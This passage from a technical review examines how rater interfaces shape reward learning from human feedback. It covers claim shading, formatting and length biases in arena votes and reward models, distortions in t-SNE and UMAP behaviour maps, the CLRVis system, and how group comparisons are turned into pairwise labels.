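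A smaller study removed one feature at a time. Each of 36 people made three comparisons with each version, or 108 per version. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. People got one fewer answer right without the links and about four fewer without the shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, but participants rated the full version as the most useful.

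### When the shading is wrong

The shading helps only if the dark claims are the ones that should decide the comparison. Suppose a user asks which painkiller works fastest, and one of two answers adds that the drug is safe to take with alcohol. That claim doesn't help answer the question, so it could get a low relevance score and appear in pale grey, even though it may be the most dangerous claim on the screen. The score would be correct in a sense, because it measures how relevant a claim is to the question rather than how much it should matter to the judgment.

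Xing's attention formula gives an idea of the possible effect. Let the safe answer be better by 2 units of true reward. With full attention (a value of 1), 88% of raters choose it. If the pale text cuts attention to the dangerous claim to a quarter, the log odds fall from 2 to 0.5, and only 62% do. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn a gap of 0.5 instead of 2. (The cut to a quarter is invented.)

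Random errors in the shading would partly cancel out over many comparisons. But if the program consistently fades a certain kind of claim, such as warnings or side remarks, raters will give those claims too little weight, and the reward model will learn the same bias.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF might introduce its own bias through the model that chooses which points to emphasise. Their safeguards are to keep the claims faithful to the original text, preserve their order and let raters see the full answers. But they did not test what happens when the relevance scores are wrong, because the smaller study only removed the shading and never showed participants misleading shading.

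The measure of accuracy also makes this problem hard to see. If the people who produced the original dataset missed a flaw, a participant who spots it and chooses the other answer counts as wrong. Shi and colleagues found that DxHF brought participants' choices closer to the consensus, but this could mean either that participants judged better or that the shading led them all to the same few claims. The researchers did not train a reward model on the choices, so the effect on a learned reward is an inference.

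### Giving raters more information and tools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the results of an annotation experiment. They started with an existing reward model and improved its training data with human judgments made under three conditions. Each model's score is its average across tests of whether it rates the better answer higher.

| What the raters had | Reward model's score | Gain |
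| --- | --- | --- |
| No new judgments (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus attributes of the task | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with outside tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the attributes, which gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the judgment was, what a good answer should have, and a guideline for that particular comparison. Under the full protocol, raters also had to check facts with a search engine, and they had other AI models run any code to see whether it worked.

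The same raters judged a different set of answer pairs in each condition. To check that the sets were comparable, Liu and colleagues first trained a reward model on each one and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is smaller than this difference, and the further 0.7 from adding the attributes is only slightly larger. The gain of 3.2 from the full protocol is much harder to attribute to differences between the sets.

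The result is measured on the learned reward, but it doesn't show the effect of layout alone. A search engine gives raters facts that may appear in neither answer, so they can recognise errors that rearranging the screen wouldn't reveal. An attribute guideline that tells raters to check the dates in an answer draws their attention to the dates, as highlighting would, but it also tells them what counts as a good answer. To isolate presentation, an experiment would have to give every rater the same attributes and tools and change only how they appear, for example by placing the guideline beside the relevant sentence for some raters and at the top of the page for others.

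### Bold text, lists and length

An answer can also contain its own emphasis. Chatbots usually write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which, for example, two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. Headings and lists split a text into visible groups, and bold makes a few words stand out, much as spacing and colour do in a chart. But here the emphasis comes from the system that raters are judging, and training can change how the system uses it.

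The largest recent measurements come from arenas, sites like Chatbot Arena that keep the competing models anonymous. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for each feature of style:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ(f) · d(f)

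The strengths are those of the two AI models that wrote the answers. For each feature f, such as the amount of bold text, d(f) is the difference between the two answers in standard deviations, and γ(f) is the fitted weight on that difference. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
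| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The figures shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together, so the figure for a feature fitted alone also reflects the effects of the others. In the last column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. These effects are modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%.

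The kind of request matters too. When Zilinskas and colleagues looked at formatting alone, bold was associated with 39% higher odds on requests for advice, but they found no clear benefit for translations, where emphasis has little use. Bold also mattered much less in conversations of several turns. Those users may have read more carefully, or people who continue a conversation may want different things.

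Length had a larger apparent effect in a smaller arena. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model from the same starting point, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the models' answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These percentages don't adjust for which model wrote the answer or for how complete it was.

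### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards now correct for these patterns. Arena.ai, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, has shown style-adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, and Compar:IA also adjusts by default. Arena.ai's method counts an answer's tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), headings, list items and bold passages. For each feature, it calculates

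d = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

If answer A has six bold passages and answer B has two, d is the difference divided by the total, which is 4/8, or 0.5. Sixty and twenty also give 0.5, because d measures the relative difference. The method then puts these values on a common scale and fits their weights together with the models' strengths. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

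The adjustment can change a model's standing considerably. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it lifted OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In Huang and colleagues' first round, a reference model from NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the adjustment, but trailed it by 1,094 to 1,095 afterwards.

The adjusted rankings are not clearly better. Bold text and lists might sway voters regardless of content, in which case the adjustment removes a bias. But better models might also organise their answers better, and then the adjustment removes part of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly reduced agreement with all seven, though every difference was within the margin of error. They conclude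 that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed can separate the two explanations, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

### When style enters the learned reward

Votes on a leaderboard show what people choose, and a reward model can learn the same preferences. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. In the easy pairs, the better answer has the richer formatting. In the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the worse answer has the richer formatting. One of the team's earlier reward models picked the better answer in 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal ones and 42.1% of hard ones, where guessing would have done better. The best of their fully curated new models scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%, so better training data can remove much of the problem.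 The test doesn't show where the earlier model's bias towards formatting came from. It could have come from human raters, from AI judges or from a real link between formatting and quality in the training data.

In Huang and colleagues' second round, each agent received the votes from the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model and had three more days to improve it. The instructions did not mention that longer answers tended to win. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's style-adjusted gap to the NVIDIA model shrank from 207 points to 35. But the median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and that model kept its place. Only half of the ten models ended up with longer answers. Longer answers may have been a real improvement for a model whose answers had been too short. The agents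 could also use other data and methods, so these changes can't all be attributed to the votes.

### Formatting and rendering

All of these studies measured the formatting of the answers, but how an interface displays that formatting is a separate choice. In the notation used for raters' views, the asterisks that mark bold text are part of the behaviour x, and the bold type a rater sees is part of g(x). Another interface might show the asterisks, which would make the same answer look cluttered instead of well organised. A reward model usually reads the text with its asterisks, whatever the raters saw, so it could learn to reward asterisks if raters used the first interface and to penalise them if raters used the second.

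Arena votes can't reveal this effect if the site renders every answer the same way. The weight for bold then combines how much people like emphasis with how strongly that site displays it. Comparing weights from different sites won't separate the two either, because the weights also vary for other reasons. Huang and colleagues used the same interface in both rounds, yet the weight for bold was 0.22 in the first and −0.01 in the second, with wide, overlapping margins of error.

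This distinction matters for training because the policy controls the formatting but not the rendering. If bold text earns a higher score, the policy can learn to use more of it, even where the emphasis doesn't help the reader. A designer could weaken that incentive by making bold less prominent to raters or showing them plain text. Researchers could measure the effect of rendering with an experiment that none of these studies ran: give two groups of raters the same answers, render the Markdown for only one group, and fit a reward model to each group's judgments.

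## Maps that place similar behaviours together

A behaviour map shows each behaviour as a dot and puts similar behaviours close together. A rater can use the map to look over thousands of robot poses at once, circle a group of dots and judge the whole group. The program that places the dots therefore influences which behaviours the rater judges together.

Making a map involves three choices:

1. The features, which are the numbers that describe each behaviour. They could be a robot's joint angles and speeds, or an embedding that a neural network computes from an image or a text.
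2. The distance, a formula for how different two behaviours are. The usual one is the straight-line distance between their features.
3. The projection, a method for placing the dots in two dimensions.

A good projection can't make up for bad features. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that if the computed similarities don't capture a group, no placement based on them will show it. Even when the similarities do capture a group, the placement can fail to show it.

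### How feature weights change the neighbours

Take the four robots from the earlier example, which were fast or slow and had good or bad posture. Count fast and good posture as 1, slow and bad posture as 0, and define the distance as

d² = w(speed) × (difference in speed)² + w(posture) × (difference in posture)²

The table shows the distance from the fast robot with good posture to each of the others.

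| Other robot | Speed weighted 4, posture 1 | Speed weighted 1, posture 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, bad posture | 1 | 2 |
| Slow, good posture | 2 | 1 |
| Slow, bad posture | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The first set of weights pairs the two fast robots and the two slow ones. The second pairs robots with the same posture.

Suppose a rater circles the two pairs on each map and says which pair is better. The true reward is speed + 2 × posture, so on the first map the fast pair has rewards of 3 and 1, and the slow pair has 2 and 0. The rater rightly prefers the fast pair on average. But if the program applies that judgment to every robot in the pair, it learns that the fast robot with bad posture (1) beats the slow robot with good posture (2), which is false. On the second map, the good-posture pair has rewards of 3 and 2 and the other pair has 1 and 0, so all four implied comparisons are correct. The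 rater saw everything and judged both maps sensibly, so the false comparison came from the first map's layout.

The weights given to different features are often accidental. If a program measures speed in metres per second and lean in degrees, a 10-degree difference in lean counts as much as a difference of 10 metres per second, so lean determines nearly all of where behaviours appear on the map. Rescaling the features fixes the units but is still a choice of weights. With an embedding, the weights come from the network's training, and usually nobody chose them.

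### How t-SNE places the dots

One of the most popular projection methods is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), introduced in 2008. It is designed to preserve which behaviours are neighbours, rather than the distances between them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes the algorithm's four steps.

1. For each behaviour i, turn its distances to the others into probabilities, so that near behaviours get high ones:

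   p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

   The sum runs over every behaviour k except i, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.
2. Average the two directions to get one number per pair. With n behaviours, P(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n.
3. Do something similar for the dots on the map, where m(i,j) is the distance between two dots:

   Q(i,j) = [1 / (1 + m(i,j)²)] / Σ [1 / (1 + m(k,l)²)]

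4. Starting from an initial layout, move the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

   KL = Σ P(i,j) · log[P(i,j) / Q(i,j)]

The divergence penalises a map more for separating similar behaviours than for placing dissimilar ones together. If P is 0.1 for a pair of similar behaviours and Q is only 0.01 because the map separates them, that pair adds 0.23 to the sum. If P is 0.01 and Q is 0.1 because the map places two dissimilar behaviours together, the pair subtracts 0.02. The second mistake raises the divergence only indirectly, since the Q values must add up to 1 and a higher Q for dissimilar pairs leaves less for similar ones.

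The formula in step 3 also falls more slowly with distance than the one in step 1, so behaviours that are only moderately different can end up far apart on the map. This creates the white gaps that people notice.

The user controls σᵢ indirectly, through a setting called perplexity. Suppose a behaviour has three others at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, they get 81%, 18% and 1% of the probability, and with σ = 2 they get 49%, 33% and 18%. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities, and it works as an effective number of neighbours, which is 1.7 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. The user picks one perplexity for the whole map, such as 30, and the program finds the σᵢ that gives each behaviour that many effective neighbours.

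This makes σᵢ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so t-SNE evens out differences in density. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), three clusters with different spreads appeared roughly the same size. A tight cluster of near-identical poses and a loose cluster of varied ones could look equally uniform to a rater.

### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, finds the two perpendicular directions in which the features vary most and plots every behaviour along them. The map tends to preserve large distances between behaviours, but groups that differ only in some other direction overlap.

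UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is closer to t-SNE. It links each behaviour to its nearest neighbours, weights each link, and then places the dots as if linked dots attracted each other and unlinked dots repelled each other. The user sets the number of neighbours, which has much the same role as perplexity in t-SNE. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster, attributes the main difference between the two methods to how UMAP places the dots, not how it models the neighbours.

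Depending on the method used to make it, a map can show groups that aren't in the data. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 added false patterns. Two standard measures of map quality gave the two maps similar scores, because they compare distances or neighbours point by point. People see groups by the gaps between them, and a map can open false gaps while moving each point only slightly relative to its neighbours.

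*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks ways of reading a map by how far a reader can trust them. Near neighbours on the map are similar. Distant dots are unrelated, but a dot twice as far away isn't twice as unrelated. Position on the page has no meaning, so a rater shouldn't expect better behaviours at the top.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't show how strong the clusters in the data are, as measured by the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 for clusters that are barely separate.

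They prove that for any data set with clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is another data set whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's but for which t-SNE can settle on exactly the same maps at every perplexity.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map. In step 1 of the algorithm, it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same.

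For example, suppose behaviours are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart across clusters, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 99 to each squared distance changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.39 and the score falls to 0.04. Behaviours in different clusters are now only 4% farther apart than behaviours in the same cluster, but t-SNE produces the same map as before.

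Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data, using measurements of 2,638 cells to build an "impostor" data set with far weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable t-SNE map. The UMAP map also looked much the same, although the clusters changed position. Running PCA before t-SNE, a common step, makes the cancellation inexact, but data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps.

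The clusters can still be real. The impostor dataset keeps the order of the distances, so each point's nearest neighbours are still correct. Earlier work had also proved that t-SNE will show clusters if the data has sufficiently well-separated ones. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even help, since random noise in many features adds about the same amount to each. But a rater can't tell whether a wide white space between two groups of robot poses stands for a large difference or a trivial one.

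### One extra point, and outliers that disappear

A map can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in a 2,000-dimensional space, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map.

In so many dimensions, random points are about equally far from each other, and their average is closer to each of them than they are to one another. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of the probability that had held the clusters together. PCA showed the clusters with or without it. A single point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the clusters' shapes. An attacker could exploit this, but nobody has reported a behaviour map that broke this way by accident.

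Outliers are a more practical worry. However far a behaviour is from everything else, its neighbour probabilities in step 1 still add up to 1, so t-SNE has to put it near something. Bergam and colleagues proved that this limits how far out any t-SNE map can place a point. In their test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. In reward learning, a rare and dangerous movement could end up inside a patch of harmless ones. A rater who circled the patch would then give the dangerous movement the same rank as the rest.

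### Maps that change from run to run

t-SNE and UMAP use random numbers, so the same data can give different maps. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. They rotated and rescaled the maps to match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. Some data sets gave nearly the same map every time. Others gave widely varying maps, and one made of three-dimensional circles appeared to have a different number of clusters from one run to the next.

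Repeating the run is a useful check, but a pattern that appears every time can still be false. When Nylund and colleagues mapped a smooth, round cloud of random points, UMAP produced the same dense and sparse areas in each run, although these areas came only from noise in the sample. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run and taking each point's median position across runs reduced this problem without much harm to the map's quality.

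If each rater gets a newly drawn map, accidental groups will differ between raters, so their effects on the reward will partly cancel out. Redrawing the map won't cancel out the effect of a false group that appears every time.

### How people read the clusters

Even on a good map, people have to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* with 60 participants, most of them graduate students. Participants saw eight data sets, each mapped by 12 methods. All the dots were grey except a few that marked a target, and participants answered by circling dots with a lasso tool. Precision is the share of circled dots that belonged to the right cluster.

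| Task | Average precision, 12 methods | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle all the clusters | 69% | UMAP, 89% |
| Circle the cluster that contains a marked dot | 67% | UMAP, 86% |
| Circle the cluster nearest to a marked one | 32% | UMAP, 44% |
| Circle the densest cluster | 29% | t-SNLE, 41% |

(t-SNLE is a linear variant of t-SNE.) On the first two tasks, t-SNE was close behind UMAP, at about 85%. So people can find clusters on these maps fairly well, but they are bad at comparing how far apart or how dense the clusters are.

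The good results probably overstate how well the maps work. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose classes at least one method could separate. They also told 20 other people the true number and sizes of the classes, then had them pick the best settings for each method. Robot poses, by contrast, often change gradually from bad to good, with no natural boundary for a rater to find.

People also like maps with clear gaps. Participants ranked UMAP and t-SNE highest for how well they separated clusters, and *DumbleDR* (2021) found that measures of visual separation predicted people's preferences well. Given what Bergam and colleagues proved, the map that raters like best may be the one that most exaggerates the clusters, which is a risk for a designer who chooses by preference.

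Even experienced users misread these maps. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and reports that practitioners frequently use the maps to study how clusters relate, although the maps often distort the distances between clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) finds that misreadings are common in a sample of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. If scientists read too much into the space between clusters, raters with a few minutes of training probably will too. For example, a rater who has found a good cluster and a bad one might assume that a cluster halfway between them is of middling quality.

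### When nearness makes things seem more alike

Placing two things close together can also change how similar they seem, even without any grouping. In *Similarity and Proximity*, Casasanto (2008) showed people pairs of words or pictures at different distances on a screen and asked them to rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 9. Across participants, every pair appeared equally often at each distance.

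| What people judged | Participants | Rating when close | Rating when far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of abstract nouns | 27 | 3.80 | 3.28 |
| Appearance of faces | 33 | 3.87 | 4.18 |
| Function of drawn objects | 40 | 6.15 | 5.97 |
| Appearance of the same objects | 40 | 5.12 | 5.28 |

People judged items placed close together as more similar when the question was about meaning or function, but less similar when it was about appearance. The last two rows are for the same drawings, so the direction of the effect depends on the kind of question rather than the kind of item.

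Casasanto suggests two explanations. The first is that placing things close together makes small visible differences easier to notice, which lowers ratings of how similar they look. The second is that similar things tend to occur together in the world, like flowers of one species in a field or cups in a cupboard. People therefore treat nearness as a sign of a shared category when the picture doesn't show how similar things are.

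Schneider and Mattes (2021), in *The effect of spatial distance between objects on categorization level*, tested the second explanation. Participants shown pairs such as an apple and an orange used a shared name like "fruit" for 57% of close pairs and 46% of distant ones. With less typical pairs, such as a lemon and a mango, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a third experiment, people rated their preference for the shared name on a 10-point scale, and closeness raised the average rating from 6.17 to 6.41.

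These effects are small, and Casasanto's participants saw the two items one after the other, whereas raters see everything on the screen at once. Still, the direction of the effects matters for maps. If an interface puts two pictures of robots side by side, nearness may help the rater spot a difference such as a bent knee. On a map of plain dots, the rater can't inspect a behaviour until they open its dot, so they may take nearness mainly as a sign that the behaviours belong together. The same could happen when raters judge text for something they can't see, such as honesty. No study has tested either prediction on raters.

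### CLRVis: a map for reward learning

CLRVis ("clusters rankings with visual assistance") was an early system that used such a map in reward learning. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues built it to get more information from each minute of a rater's time (*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, 2022). Kompatscher and colleagues later used a tree instead of a map in their own tool for comparing groups.

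Each round of CLRVis works as follows:

1. The current policy controls the simulated robot, and the program collects 2,000 single states from what happens.
2. A neural network turns the picture of each state into 512 numbers. The program trains it on randomly cropped pictures, so that two crops of the same picture get similar numbers and crops of different pictures don't.
3. PCA reduces these numbers to 50, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 draws the map.
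4. The rater points at dots to see the pictures behind them, lassos several clusters of states that seem equally good, and types their order into a text box.
5. The program treats every state in a higher cluster as better than every state in a lower one, fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the policy on the new reward.

Zhang and colleagues tried it on three tasks: a robot arm that had to reach a dot (Reacher), a two-legged "cheetah" that had to stand on its head, and a swimming robot that had to curl into a horseshoe. They tested it against a version of Christiano and colleagues' system in which raters compare one pair of single states at a time. The table shows how much rater time each method needed to reach the pairwise method's best result.

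| Task | Pairwise comparisons | CLRVis | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 2.5 |
| Cheetah | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 6.9 |

On the swimming task, both methods quickly came close to a policy trained on the true reward.

Most of the raters were simulated. The pairwise one made no mistakes and took three seconds per answer, the fastest average in Christiano and colleagues' study. Those assumptions favoured the older, pairwise method. The simulated CLRVis rater grouped dots by their position on the map, dropped small or high-variance groups, and chose groups whose average true rewards were evenly spaced. It then ranked them by those averages, so its only errors came from groups that mixed good and bad states. A real rater can also misjudge a group or fail to find the useful ones.

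Zhang and colleagues checked the simulation with a real person on Reacher and the swimming task, in three training runs each. The person did about as well as the simulation on Reacher. On the swimming task the person did better, but only because one simulated run went badly. They did not run this check on the cheetah task, where the saving was largest, because it would have taken too much of a person's time.

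The raters also judged still pictures, so the method suits tasks where one frame is enough to judge the behaviour. A picture can show that the cheetah is upright, but it can't show whether the cheetah is halfway through a good backflip.

These results measure what the system learned, but CLRVis differs from the pairwise method both in collecting feedback on groups and in arranging the states on a map. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same groups without a map, or a map with a different projection, so the layout's contribution to the saving is unknown.

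### The loop between the map and the reward model

The first map uses only the pictures. After the first round of feedback, CLRVis also uses the reward model's own embedding of each state. The program joins it to the picture embedding, and the squared distance between two states becomes

d² = (distance between pictures)² + (distance between reward embeddings)²

By design, states to which the reward model gives similar rewards move closer together on the next map. If the model is right, the rater finds equally good states already grouped together. On Reacher, Zhang and colleagues compared maps from before any feedback with maps from after four and eight rounds. States with similar true rewards moved closer together, and the maps became much easier to divide into clusters.

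The same mechanism could preserve a mistake. Suppose that A and C are good headstands and B is a cheetah about to fall over. After the first round, the reward model wrongly treats A and B alike and gives C a different score. The squared distances might then be:

| Pair | Pictures | Reward embeddings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A's nearest neighbour is C when the map uses only the pictures, but B when it also uses the reward embedding. The rater may then lasso A and B together. CLRVis compares states only across clusters, so it will record no comparison between the two. Both will also win and lose against the same states in that round, which pushes their scores towards each other and makes the next map even more likely to place them close together. The rater's only indication that A and B were equally good was a loop drawn around two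 dots that were already neighbours.

CLRVis partly counters this with a picture embedding that doesn't depend on the reward model. The program trains this embedding again for each new set of states, so it keeps separating states that look different. This helps less if the difference is hard to see in the picture, or if the reward embedding contains larger numbers than the picture embedding, which would dominate the distance just as lean measured in degrees does. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any step that balances the two embeddings.

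The rater can also point at the dots and notice that B is falling. But nobody will check 2,000 pictures in every round. If a cluster of 100 states contains 10 bad ones and the rater looks at five at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is 58%. A rater who does find bad states can circle them as a separate cluster, which would produce the missing comparisons.

Random exploration is a third safeguard. Zhang and colleagues noticed that training sometimes got stuck on poor policies, and suspected that the maps showed too little variety. They made the robot switch from its policy to random movements at a random moment in each episode, which adds states that the current policy would avoid. The rater then has more chances to find a counterexample, although the reward embedding still influences where the new states appear on the map. Redrawing the map each round may also break up groups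 that arose by chance, but not groups whose members the reward model represents as similar.

How these forces balance is an open question, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the loop. They ran no version without the reward embedding, and they did not introduce an early mistake to see whether later rounds would correct it. Their experiments also could not show how human raters might contribute to the problem, because the simulated rater ranked clusters by their true average reward, not by a quick look at a few pictures. The final policies came close to those trained on the true reward, so any early mistakes did little lasting damage on these tasks. But the tasks were simple, with rewards that depended on a single distance or on one or two joint angles.

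## Comparing whole groups of behaviours

A reward model scores behaviours one at a time and usually learns from pairs. An interface that collects judgments on groups therefore needs an extra step to turn "group A is better than group B" into labels such as "behaviour x is better than behaviour y". One group judgment can produce hundreds of these labels.

### One judgment, many labels

Suppose group A contains behaviours with true rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1, and group B contains behaviours with 5, 5, 4 and 4. The averages are 6.25 and 4.5, so a rater who judges by the average rightly prefers A.

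The program can expand this judgment by pairing each member of A with each member of B. The 9, 8 and 7 are better than everything in B, but the 1 is worse, so every pair containing the 1 gets the wrong label. The program can instead pair each behaviour only once, but the pair containing the 1 is still labelled wrongly, whichever member of B it includes.

| Method | Labels | Wrong labels | Error rate |
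| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every cross pair | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Each behaviour once | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The rater made no mistake, yet a quarter of the labels are false with either method.

The labels also leave out the order within each group. The 9 and the 1 are further apart than any other two behaviours on the screen, but no label separates them. Each has four wins from the cross pairs, or one win from the single pairing.

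A rater who spots the 1 can fix this by moving it to group B. Group A is then 9, 8, 7 and group B is 5, 5, 4, 4, 1. All 15 pairs between the groups are correct, and one of them compares the 9 with the 1. Label quality therefore depends on whether the rater looks closely enough to find the exceptions.

A single mistake in comparing two groups can produce many wrong labels at once. Suppose each judgment has a 10% chance of being wrong. Sixteen separate judgments on pairs will produce 1.6 wrong labels on average, and the correct labels will nearly always outnumber them. One judgment on two perfectly uniform groups of four also produces 16 labels, of which 1.6 are wrong on average, but there is a 10% chance that all 16 are wrong. The 16 labels from one judgment therefore carry less information than labels from 16 separate judgments, although the fitting procedure treats them the same.

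Taking every cross pair also gives large groups a lot of weight. A judgment on two groups of 30 produces 900 labels, so it counts as much in the loss as 900 judgments on single pairs. This could matter in a case Kompatscher and colleagues describe, where a robot learning to walk mostly falls over early in training. If nearly all the labels come from the obvious judgment that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs labels from less obvious judgments, for example that crawling forward is better than lying still.

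*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a tool that compares a group of m behaviours with a group of n by sampling max(m, n) pairs instead of all m × n. Every behaviour appears in at least one pair. Groups of eight and three therefore give eight labels instead of 24. In an earlier attempt that used every pair, the policies often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the behaviour although much better behaviours exist. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

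The number of pairs may not be the only cause. CLRVis also labels every pair of states from different clusters, so one ranking of five clusters of 20 states produces 10 × 400 = 4,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its policies got stuck because the states lacked variety, and concluded that the noise from using clusters did not significantly affect their overall results.

A program could also avoid the expansion altogether and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to group averages:

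P(A preferred to B) = exp(average r in A) / [exp(average r in A) + exp(average r in B)]

With the true rewards above, this formula gives group A an 85% chance of winning. It does not imply that the behaviour with a reward of 1 is better than any other, so a later judgment that this behaviour is bad would not contradict it. However, when the groups really are uniform, the formula supports a weaker conclusion about each behaviour. It also assumes that the rater judges each group by its average. A rater who cares most about the worst case would choose group B, whose worst member has a reward of 4. Neither team used this formula.

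### When judging groups reduces mistakes

Judging a group can be easier than judging a single behaviour, because the rater's errors partly average out. Suppose a rater's impression of each behaviour is its true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When two behaviours differ by 1 point, the rater picks the wrong one 24% of the time. When two uniform groups of four differ by 1 point, the error in each average is half as large, and the rater picks the wrong group 8% of the time.

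Variation within the groups has the opposite effect. If rewards in both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the averages differ by D, the share of cross pairs in which the "losing" behaviour is better is Φ(−D / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this share for D = 1 when the rater picks the right group.

| Spread within each group (s) | Wrong labels |
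| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 36% |

Group comparisons reduce wrong labels only when the clips within each group vary little compared with the rater's error in judging them. The rater must also watch every clip and make independent errors on them. If the camera hides the same flaw in all four clips of a group, the rater makes the same error on each, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

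### From movements to a tree

The program sorts the behaviours into initial groups. Kompatscher and colleagues worked with simulated robots, where each moment of a clip is a list of joint angles and positions, often 20 or more values long. Clips can differ in length, and the same movement can start at different times, so the program can't simply compare clips moment by moment.

It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one clip to line it up with the other before measuring the difference. Suppose one robot's knee angle goes 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and another's goes 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, making the same bend one step later. Comparing the first five moments directly gives a total difference of 4, but after alignment the difference is 0.

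This removes accidental differences in timing, but it can also remove important ones. The distance between a quick bend and a slow one can be near zero if the numbers describing them don't include velocities. If the goal is to move quickly, the program could then group good and bad behaviours together.

Next, the program builds a tree by hierarchical clustering. Each behaviour starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. Small clusters near the ends of the branches contain very similar behaviours, and clusters become larger and more varied towards the root.

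The tree depends on the rule the program uses to measure the distance between clusters with several members. If four behaviours sit at positions 0, 3, 7 and 12 on a line, the ones at 0 and 3 merge first, and the next merge depends on the rule.

| Distance between clusters | Next merge | Two largest branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between their nearest members | 7 with 0 and 3 | {0, 3, 7} and {12} |
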